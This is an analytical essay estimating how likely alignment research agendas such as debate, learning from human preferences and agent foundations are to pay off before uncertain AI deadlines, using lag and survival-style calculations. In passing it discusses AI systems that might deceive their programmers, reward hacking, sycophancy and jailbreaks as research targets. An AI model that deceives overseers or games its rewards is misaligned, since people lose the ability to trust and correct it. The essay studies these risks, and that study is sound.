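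The value of today's work is the difference it makes to the AI's chances. If an AI had a 15% chance of completing an agenda in time from scratch and a 20% chance from a half-finished human theory, the human work would add five percentage points. Nesov gives no such figures. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, estimates that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, though he doesn't derive the number. He agrees that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than none, but thinks the time would be better spent on existing systems or policy. He also worries that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI, and that theorists have a motive to believe their work still matters.

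One practical difficulty raised in the longer discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* was that someone has to tell the AI to pursue the agenda. One commenter expected the heads of AI companies to decide this, so researchers would need to win their respect first. Another replied that outsiders could direct the work, because at least one company would probably keep selling access to nearly the best models. Others doubted that this would last, since companies might keep their computing power for their own research or restrict the most dangerous models to a few large customers.

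A harder objection is that people may not be able to trust an AI with this research. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems they thought people could not safely delegate to machines. For example, people can't safely rely on an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design AI that doesn't deceive. They expected understanding these problems to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or in a hundred, so their case for starting early didn't depend on a lag either.

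But Soares and Fallenstein accept that early AI systems could do some of the remaining work if people could trust the results enough. They think people first need a solid theoretical understanding of the task. For example, someone who understands probability theory could ask an AI for faster ways to approximate it. Someone without that theory could ask only for "good ways" to revise beliefs and would struggle to judge the answer. Nesov's plan therefore has its own deadline, because people have to understand an agenda well enough to check the AI's work before they hand it over. If that takes as long as Soares expects sequential work to take, the AI will arrive before the theory is ready.

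## What does alignment research's own record show so far?

Alignment research has no measured success rate or lag distribution. Of six well-known agendas, only learning from human preferences has clearly reached widely used products, about five years after its best-known paper, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as a payoff for alignment. Nobody has yet shown that any of the six can keep highly capable AI systems safe. Most are still open, and records of what happened to older ideas are incomplete.

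### Fixing the list in advance

If an analyst in 2026 listed alignment agendas from memory, the list would favor those that companies adopted or that still have active researchers. It might well omit quantilizers, proposed AI systems that deliberately stop short of the most extreme way to reach a goal. A study that follows agendas forward in time therefore has to start from a list published before anyone knew the outcomes.

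MIRI's technical agenda from 2014 is one such list, though it covers only the mathematics of rational agents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cast a wider net. They listed five practical problems that can lead to accidents:

- avoiding side effects, meaning harm that a system does on the way to its goal
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task
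- scalable supervision, or training a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without causing damage
- distributional shift, or coping with situations unlike the training data

The list contains problems rather than agendas, and researchers can attack each problem in several ways. An analyst using the list would have to find every approach to side effects, for example, and decide whether success means that one approach came into use or that the problem went away.

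Basing the cohort on a later list instead would make success look rarer than it was. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revised the 2016 collection with "five years of hindsight" but concentrated on problems that remained unsolved, so it would omit any that researchers had solved by then.

The "Shallow review", a yearly list that began in 2023, is the closest thing to a register of agendas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 agendas. For most of them, it lists the researchers involved, recent publications and published criticisms, often with a rough estimate of how many people work on the agenda full time.

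The series mainly lists agendas that are active when the editors compile each edition, which introduces length bias. An agenda that ran from 2015 to 2025 could appear in all three editions, but one that began and ended in 2021 could appear only in an appendix of inactive ideas. An analyst could reduce the bias by following only agendas that first appear in 2024 or later. Even then, a new entry may be an old agenda under a new heading, because the editors change their categories from year to year.

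Older overviews could supply other cohorts. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* mentions several, including Evan Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Those 11 would make a small cohort that nobody could change afterward.

### Six agendas

The six agendas below are an illustration, not a sample, because the choice depends on knowing in 2026 which ones became prominent. They differ in what researchers actually do:

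- **Learning from human preferences:** People compare pairs of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.
- **Debate:** Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Supporters expect true claims to be easier to defend than false ones, which would let people supervise systems that know more than they do.
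- **Agent foundations:** Researchers develop a mathematical theory of rational agents.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** These tools break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people can recognize, such as deception.
- **Limiting side effects:** Researchers try to measure how much a system changes its surroundings and to penalize unnecessary changes.
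- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** A weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

| Agenda | Start event | Years to October 2026 | Latest status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Paper by Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | 9.3 | Standard part of training at most large AI companies in 2025 | Paid off if deployment is enough, otherwise open |
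| Debate | Paper by Irving and colleagues, May 2018 | 8.4 | Active in 2025 at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute | Open |
| Agent foundations | MIRI's technical agenda, December 2014 | 11.8 | Ten publications on the 2025 list | Open |
| Sparse autoencoders | First papers on language models, autumn 2023 | 3.0 | 44 publications on the 2025 list, but one leading team has cut back | Open |
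| Limiting side effects | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016 | 10.3 | Apparently inactive or renamed by 2023, with related research on power-seeking in 2025 | Abandoned or merged |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | OpenAI paper, December 2023 | 2.8 | Four publications on the 2025 list | Open |

One of the six has reached the end event if deployment counts, and none has if the end event is proof of safety in highly capable systems, but neither figure is a success rate.

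An analyst could easily record debate as abandoned when it was not. *Appendices to the live agendas*, published with the 2023 review, puts debate in a "Graveyard" with a note that it now goes by other names. Two years later, debate had its own entry again. Arb Research lists a new debate protocol, an experiment on controversial claims and a sketch of how debate could support a formal argument that a system is safe.

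For agent foundations, the outcome depends on whether a theorem counts as the end event. MIRI's 2014 agenda included the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI researchers published an answer, logical induction, in 2016, so the lag to a solution on paper was about two years. But if the end event is use in an AI system, it still has not occurred almost 12 years after the agenda, and the 2023 appendix lists logical inductors among the ideas that seem to be dead.

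Researchers disagree about what else agent foundations has achieved. In the comments on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one early contributor doubts that it has much connection to aligning the AI systems now being developed, and calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter suspects that intelligence is too complicated for elegant theories. A defender replies that physics would have looked equally unpromising before Newton, and that only a few people have seriously tried to find such theories of intelligence. If so few have tried, the lack of results is weak evidence that the approach can't work, though it is better evidence that the approach won't succeed soon at the present level of effort. MIRI itself moved its main effort to policy in 2024.

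Arb Research estimates in its review that 50 to 100 people work full time on sparse autoencoders, but the method is contested. The review also lists a Google DeepMind post whose title reports "negative results" on practical tasks and says the team is "deprioritising" the method. Other critics have found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, which raises doubts about whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. The 44 publications show that the field is active, but a field can be very active without getting any closer to its end event.

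Whether weak-to-strong generalization counts as abandoned depends on whether the analyst tracks the team or the idea. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured, and gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), the project did not last a year. An analyst tracking the team would therefore record an abandonment with a fairly clear date. Researchers elsewhere have continued the work (between 2 and 20 of them, according to Arb Research), so the agenda is still open.

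Limiting side effects is the hardest of the six to classify. The 2023 appendix lists impact measures and side effects in the graveyard, with an arrow pointing to "power aversion", the idea of training AI systems not to gain more power than they need. It describes the state of research on power aversion as unknown and separately mentions a researcher who was working on side effects. By 2025 a few people were studying power-seeking with formal models. An analyst could reasonably call this work either a continuation of the 2016 agenda or a different agenda.

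### One agenda with several lags

Learning from human preferences can count as a quick success or an unfinished project, depending on which dates one chooses. In a 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's comparisons of short video clips. In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already published a method for learning robot behavior from an expert's rankings, and in 2016, Amodei and colleagues had listed scalable supervision, the problem that human feedback helps to address.

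Several events could also mark the end of the lag. One came in January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback, the default for its developer customers. Another came that November, when it released ChatGPT to the public. A much stricter standard would end the lag only when there is good evidence that training with human feedback makes highly capable systems safe.

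| Start event | Lag to InstructGPT | Lag to ChatGPT | Lag to evidence of safety in highly capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking method, 2011 | About 10 years | About 11 years | No payoff after 15 years |
| List of problems, June 2016 | 5.6 years | 6.4 years | No payoff after 10 years |
| Preferences paper, June 2017 | 4.6 years | 5.5 years | No payoff after 9 years |

The 4.6 years are a fair measure of how quickly a company adopted a technique that improved its products, but a poor guide to when research will make advanced AI safe, because the agenda is right-censored for that outcome. Research with commercial value is also probably more likely to be deployed. A method that reduced a rare danger without making a chatbot more useful could take much longer to reach customers.

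The strict end event has the opposite weakness, since it is hard to say what evidence would be sufficient or when it became available. According to Arb Research, "iterative alignment", the broader practice of adjusting a model's behavior after checking its output, relies partly on the hope that AI systems will find it hard to deceive people without practice. If that hope is wrong, good behavior in today's models would be weak evidence about how more capable ones will behave.

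Some researchers think the remaining problems are manageable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimated probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer itself thinks some of the biggest problems are far from solved, and Gleave (2025) writes in *AI in 2025* that deception by AI systems became more visible that year. The optimists' judgments are forecasts, so an analyst can't count them as payoffs.

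A measured drop in bad behavior might serve as an end event between deployment and safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The ten targets included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Such results have clear dates, and other teams can check them. But a benchmark score is like a surrogate endpoint in a cancer trial, which can improve without patients living longer. It also covers only failures people already know how to test for, in systems they can still supervise.

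### Was ChatGPT a payoff for alignment?

People who agree that human feedback reached the market still disagree about whether to call that a success for alignment. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo argues that the research leading to InstructGPT was impressive engineering, but that someone who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work. He considers the launch of ChatGPT one of the events that most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. On this view, the best-known success of human feedback research may have left less time for the rest of alignment research.

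Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives WebGPT as another example from his time there. The project let language models browse the internet. John Schulman, who led it, justified it on safety grounds, saying roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers motivated by alignment joined the project, and it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A list of alignment projects drawn up in 2021 could have included WebGPT. An analyst using that list now would have to decide whether ChatGPT's commercial success was the result WebGPT's researchers had in mind.

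According to Ngo, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 paper, doubts that human feedback was very important to ChatGPT. Christiano thinks the effect would have been similar if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good dialogues. Ngo objects that OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. He adds to OpenAI's statement that the larger model had also learned from examples of good answers. This detail is crucial because a comparison with the original GPT-3 would show only that some extra training helped, not that human preferences did. Ngo also points to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no training of this kind and gave fairly unhinged answers. Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

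Christiano's argument complicates the measurement of lags. The more human feedback contributed to ChatGPT, the stronger the evidence that the agenda paid off in use, but the more the agenda also sped up AI, which may have caused harm.

Some readers of Ngo's earlier retrospective asked what would have happened without any public alignment research. One suggested that AI capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, in which case researchers may not have had a better option. Another thought that Anthropic, an AI company founded by people worried about the risks, had produced good alignment research that a different leading company would not have done. A lag study can't settle this because it records when an end event occurred, not whether the world is better off for it.

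### Why the record is incomplete

The most basic limit is short follow-up. Medical cohorts typically had 15 to 20 years of it, while the oldest agenda in the table has had less than 12 and two have had about three. Because most agendas are still open, the record provides almost no evidence about F(t) beyond the first decade or about how many agendas will ever succeed.

The field's growth lowers the average age of its agendas further. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. If the number of new agendas had grown steadily at that rate, about 42% of all agendas ever started would be less than three years old. Lags measured from the early successes of such a field would also look too short.

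The reviews can't be used to count starts. They had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the editors also searched harder. In 2025 the editors spent about two hours on each entry, up from the one hour reported in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and added a systematic search of scientific papers.

Agendas also change names. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, appeared in the 2023 review under "Social-instinct AGI". The editors left him out of the 2024 edition, then restored the entry after he commented that he was still working. In 2025 he appeared under "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Someone matching the lists by title would count one abandoned agenda and one new one, even though Byrnes had been working throughout.

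The name of a research idea can disappear because the idea failed or because everyone adopted it. The 2023 appendix describes "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, as absorbed rather than dead, because nearly all work on language models now falls under it. An analyst would have to read the research to tell absorption from failure.

Abandonment is even harder to see. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* said in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". The 2025 graveyard has two entries, one of which is half of an industrial laboratory. It includes only agendas known to be inactive, so the share it lists, about 3%, isn't a failure rate. Arb Research asked many of the people behind quiet agendas whether the editors had missed something, which should reduce the number of agendas wrongly counted as abandoned but can't recover agendas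 that nobody mentioned.

The list is also selective. Arb Research concedes that it mostly captures work that researchers can already write papers about, so it probably omits ideas that were abandoned before producing a paper. The list has also contained errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, found that the list gave nonexistent titles for three of the company's publications, although the links were correct, and that a listed critique appeared to be invented. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors. The editors corrected the entry, but an analyst would still need to check each record against the original work.

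### Attempts to score past agendas

Nobody appears to have published a study that records the outcome of each alignment agenda on a dated list. The closest attempts have a different purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) reexamined three of the five problems listed in 2016, matched each with a real case and looked at what the original definitions had missed. This comparison helps to show whether the 2016 list described real dangers, but not whether the research that the list encouraged had reduced them.

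*How Hard a Problem is Alignment* offers a guess that the field as a whole is about 10% to 20% done. That figure doesn't show how likely any one agenda is to succeed. Alignment could be 15% done because one agenda had succeeded and the rest had failed, or because dozens had each made a little progress and none had finished. An agenda's prospects would be very different in these two cases, and only a record of individual outcomes could distinguish them.

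## How should a historical lag be adjusted before it is applied to an alignment agenda?

A lag taken from an older field is useful only for estimating the chance that an alignment agenda succeeds before the deadline. That estimate also requires the probability that the agenda ever succeeds, a set of possible deadlines and the agenda's age.

### The chance of a payoff before an uncertain deadline

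Nobody knows when the deadline is, so the analyst gives each possible deadline a probability and finds the share of eventual successes that would arrive before it. The average of those shares, weighted by the probabilities, replaces the single value of F(t):

chance of payoff before the deadline = p × average of F(t) over the possible deadlines

In the invented field from the discussion of bias, 10% of projects pay off, and their lags are 5, 15, 25 or 35 years equally often. Suppose a new project has a deadline of 4, 10 or 20 years, each equally likely. The shares of successes that arrive in time are 0%, 25% and 50%, which average 25%. The chance of a payoff before the deadline is therefore 0.10 × 25% = 2.5%.

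An analyst who had only the 800 payoffs observed by year 40, and treated them as if they were all the projects, would estimate 40%, which is about 16 times too high. That estimate is the average of three shares. None of the 800 took less than four years, 350 (44%) took less than ten, and 600 (75%) took less than 20.

Planning for only the most likely deadline can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the deadline has a two-thirds chance of being four years away and a one-third chance of being 20 years away. No project pays off within four years, so someone who considered only that deadline would put the chance of a payoff in time at zero. The correct figure is 0.10 × (1/3 × 50%) = 1.7%, all of it from the 20-year deadline.

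### The "overdue" error

Suppose a project in the same field has run for 20 years without a payoff. The list of successes includes 200 that took longer than 20 years, and 150 of those took 25 years. An analyst with only this list would give the project a 75% chance (150/200) of paying off in the next ten years.

The correct calculation starts with all the projects. Of every 1,000, 100 eventually succeed, and 50 of those have done so by year 20. That leaves 950 projects without a payoff, and only 25 of them pay off in the next ten years, so the chance is 25/950 = 2.6%. In general, for a project that has gone s years without a payoff, the chance of a payoff in the next t years is:

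p × (F(s + t) − F(s)) / (1 − p × F(s))

The numerator is the share of all projects that pay off during those t years, and the denominator is the share that had not paid off when the period began. The table compares the two calculations for projects of different ages.

| Years without a payoff | Chance in the next ten years, using only the list | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 56% | 2.6% |
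| 20 | 75% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 2.7% |

A project's chance of paying off in the next ten years hardly changes as it ages, and its chance of ever paying off falls from 10% at the start to 2.7% after 30 years. To someone with only the list of successes, the project looks more overdue every decade, until a payoff seems certain. Most of this error arises because the list omits failures. For the 20-year-old project, correcting only for truncation would lower the estimate from 75% to 50%.

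Agent foundations is almost 12 years old, but its age would not show that it is close to paying off, even if successful theories typically took 15 years to find a use. An agenda that will never pay off would also reach 12 years without finding a use. In medicine, technologies still untested in humans after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to be tested later.

### Why the errors do not cancel

Missing failures and truncation both make an early payoff look too likely, while start dates that are too early make it look less likely. These errors may not balance, because each depends on the deadline in a different way.

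Suppose the analyst's start dates for past projects are all 6.25 years earlier than the event that starts the clock for a new project. The mean lag on the list rises from 13.75 years to exactly 20, the true mean. The estimates for particular deadlines are still badly wrong:

| Deadline | Estimate from the list with early start dates | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 2.5% |
| 20 years | 44% | 5% |
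| 30 years | 75% | 7.5% |

The early start dates lengthen the quickest lags from 5 years to 11.25, so the analyst rules out a payoff within ten years even though one is possible. Leaving out the failures makes the estimates for the two longer deadlines about nine or ten times too high. Adjusting the lags cannot fix this for a distant deadline, because nearly all successes arrive by then and the correct chance is close to p whatever the lags are.

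### When the payoff probability matters

A funder who is only ranking agendas can sometimes ignore p, the probability that an agenda ever succeeds. Suppose two new agendas have the same cost, the same value if they succeed and the same p. Averaged over the possible deadlines, a success would arrive in time 10% of the time for the first agenda and 30% of the time for the second. The second is then three times as likely to succeed in time, whether p is 5% or 50%.

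The funder can't ignore p when comparing research with something else. Suppose the same money could pay for policy work with a 3% chance of an equally valuable result. The second agenda's chance is p × 30%, which is more than 3% only if p is above 10%. (For a decision about extra money, each chance should be the increase that the money would produce, since an agenda may succeed without it.)

If the agendas have already run for different lengths of time, p, the chance that an agenda ever works, no longer cancels exactly, because it also appears in the denominator of the formula for older projects. When p is 10%, the denominator is always between 0.9 and 1, so p could change the ranking only if the agendas were nearly tied. Assuming the same p for every agenda is a bigger risk, because a new mathematical theory of agents and a better way to filter training data probably don't have the same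 chance of ever working.

### A procedure for adjusting a lag

1. Define the start event and the end event, and choose events that people can recognize when they happen. They must match the events in the historical data.
2. Count the agenda's age from the same start event. If the historical lags start with a first paper, the agenda's age does too, even if serious funding came later.
3. Estimate p from a cohort that includes failures, or give a range. The share of projects that had succeeded when a cohort study ended is roughly a minimum for p.
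4. Correct the lag distribution for truncation, with the reverse-time method if the start dates are available. If they are not, use one distribution that is probably too fast and one that is probably too slow.
5. List the possible deadlines and give each a probability. If the end event is a published result, subtract the time that AI developers would need to put it to use.
6. Calculate the chance for each combination of assumptions and report the range.

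It is best to write down the events that define the lag before calculating it, because someone who has already seen the answer can usually find a start date that makes a favorite agenda look better.

### Deadlines in late 2026

Recent forecasts put the deadline anywhere from about a year to more than two decades away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

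Their main new evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish, and that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. The study also covers only one company. Most of Lifland and colleagues' simple models give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several extrapolate recent Anthropic figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

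At the other extreme, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lee reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean-language comparison of forecasts, that the panel used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. That prediction is hard to use as a deadline because nobody can tell what would count as reaching it.

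Recent AI progress is a good reason to give the shorter forecasts more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that expert forecasters had expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. But 18 months of results can't settle a disagreement about 2050.

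The forecasts also change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, which comes before a superhuman researcher, is the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Seven months later, he was among those expecting the superhuman researcher in 2027. In August, according to AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, who later co-wrote the November forecast, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance for later dates.

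Each of these milestones is only an approximate deadline for alignment research. Developers would need some results before they train a superhuman researcher, but other results could still help with later systems. An agreed pause would also delay the deadline. The forecasts from August assume development goes as fast as technically feasible.

### A worked example for debate

Debate is a suitable test case because it is several years old and has not clearly succeeded. The calculation below depends on assumptions that a reader could reasonably replace.

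| Input | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start event | The first debate paper, May 2018 | Easy to date |
| End event | A developer uses debate on a released model, and a published test shows that it helps people judge answers they could not check alone | A choice that requires both use and evidence |
| Age | 8.5 years in November 2026 | Counted from the start event |
| p | 5% or 20% | About the shares in clinical use in two medical cohorts (5% and 19%) |
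| Fast lags | Spread evenly from 0 to 20 years | A median of 10 years, as from first animal study to drug approval |
| Slow lags | Spread evenly from 0 to 50 years | A median of 25 years, close to the 24 years from a drug's first preparation to a famous study |
| Deadline | 1 year or 24 years | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, or AGI in 2050 |

The ten-year median is probably too short because it leaves out therapies that had not yet been approved, and the 24-year median may be measured from too early a date. A range of 10 to 24 years is plausible if alignment is similar to medicine.

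With p = 20% and fast lags, 42.5% of eventual successes would have arrived by now, and the remaining 57.5% would arrive within 24 years. The chance of a payoff by the long deadline is therefore

(0.20 × 57.5%) / (1 − 0.20 × 42.5%) = 12.6%

| p | Lags | Chance by late 2027 | Chance by late 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Slow | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 5% | Fast | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 20% | Slow | 0.4% | 9.9% |
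| 20% | Fast | 1.1% | 12.6% |

If the two deadlines are equally likely, the chance is between 1.3% and 6.8%. If the short deadline has an 80% probability, it is between 0.6% and 3.4%. An analyst who used the same lags but left out the failures would put the chance of a payoff by 2050 at 58% to 100%.

The choice of deadline changes the result by a factor of 11 to 24, and the choice of p changes it by a factor of about four. The choice between fast and slow lags changes it by a factor of at most 2.6, and makes little difference for the 2050 deadline. Better data on historical lags would therefore help less here than a better estimate of either p or the deadline. Faster lags could also lower debate's chance of success, which would now be zero if every success in its field arrived within eight years.

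Knowledge of the agenda itself can improve on this range. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate and similar methods may not work because they lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions or errors. Geoffrey Irving, one of its authors, also co-wrote the 2018 paper that introduced debate, so the criticism does not come from a hostile outsider. It is a reason to slightly prefer the lower half of the range. The adjustment should be small because the calculation already includes debate's 8.5 years without a payoff, which this problem may partly explain.

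### Is a rough lag better than none?

People have to choose among agendas with or without good data, and even a rough historical lag may be better than a guess. An explicit estimate of 25 years is easier to challenge than a general feeling that theory is slow. A rough lag may also be enough for a decision. If the deadline is a year away and hardly any comparable research has produced useful results in less than four years, it doesn't matter whether the average lag is 15 or 25 years.

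But using a lag without a payoff probability can give a worse estimate than using no lag. Someone who knew only that 10% of projects in the invented field ever succeed could infer that a new project's chance of succeeding by its deadline was at most 10%. The true chance, given the three equally likely deadlines, is 2.5%, so this person would be off by at most 7.5 percentage points. Someone with 800 accurately measured lags but no record of failures would estimate 40% and be off by more than 37 percentage points.

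A list of successes can still give a useful upper limit on a new project's chance of succeeding by its deadline. That chance can't exceed the share of eventual successes that arrive in time, because p, the chance of eventual success, is at most 100%. Truncation makes this share look too large, so the limit still holds if the start dates are not too early and the new project resembles the old ones. If only 2% of the successes on the list took less than five years, a new agenda with a five-year deadline has at most a 2% chance of meeting it. If 60% of them did, the agenda's chance could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A rough lag is therefore more useful for showing that an agenda will probably miss its deadline than for showing that it will meet it.

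### If AI systems do the research

All these lags come from research by people. If AI systems do most of the research, as Nesov expects when he defends leaving half-finished theories for them, decades of research might take months, and the historical lags would no longer apply.

Faster research alone can't raise the chance of a payoff above p, the chance that a project eventually succeeds. If AI made every lag in the invented field negligible, all the eventual successes would come before the deadline, and the chance of a payoff would rise from 2.5% to 10%, the value of p. To raise it further, AI would have to complete projects that people never would. More realistically, some steps would also remain as slow as before. Suppose a 25-year lag includes four years of testing and adoption that AI can't shorten. If AI does the other 21 years of work ten times as fast, the lag is 2.1 + 4 = 6.1 years.

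Faster research may also bring the deadline closer. Suppose AI halves every lag in the invented field and the time to each deadline. The lags become 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 years and the deadlines become 2, 5 and 10 years, but the chance of a payoff in time is still 2.5%. AI raises that chance only if it speeds up alignment research more than the development of more capable AI. Individual researchers' reports are a poor measure of either speedup. The Indian Express says Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's benchmark progress had only about doubled. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is large.

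Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI can greatly speed up alignment research when success is easy to measure. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an April test of weak-to-strong generalization, in which nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak and a strong model, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But the best method had no statistically significant effect on one of Anthropic's production models. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for reducing each of seven kinds of failure. However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning AI method was the best of about 150. A later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*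 (2026), and both versions leave out problems where people can't easily check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers working on those problems to make mistakes that human reviewers miss. Starting from a human idea did not improve the results of Chen and colleagues' AI researchers, but people had already chosen the benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role in creating a benchmark, especially in coming up with ideas.

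An analyst can therefore use much shorter lags for an agenda whose end event is a better score on an accepted test. Debate's end event in the worked example partly fits this description because it includes a published test, but someone must also design a test that shows whether people are judging correctly. If the analyst reran the calculation assuming that AI completes all the remaining work before the end of 2027, the chance that debate reaches its end event by then would rise from 0.1–1.1% to 3–17%, with p unchanged.
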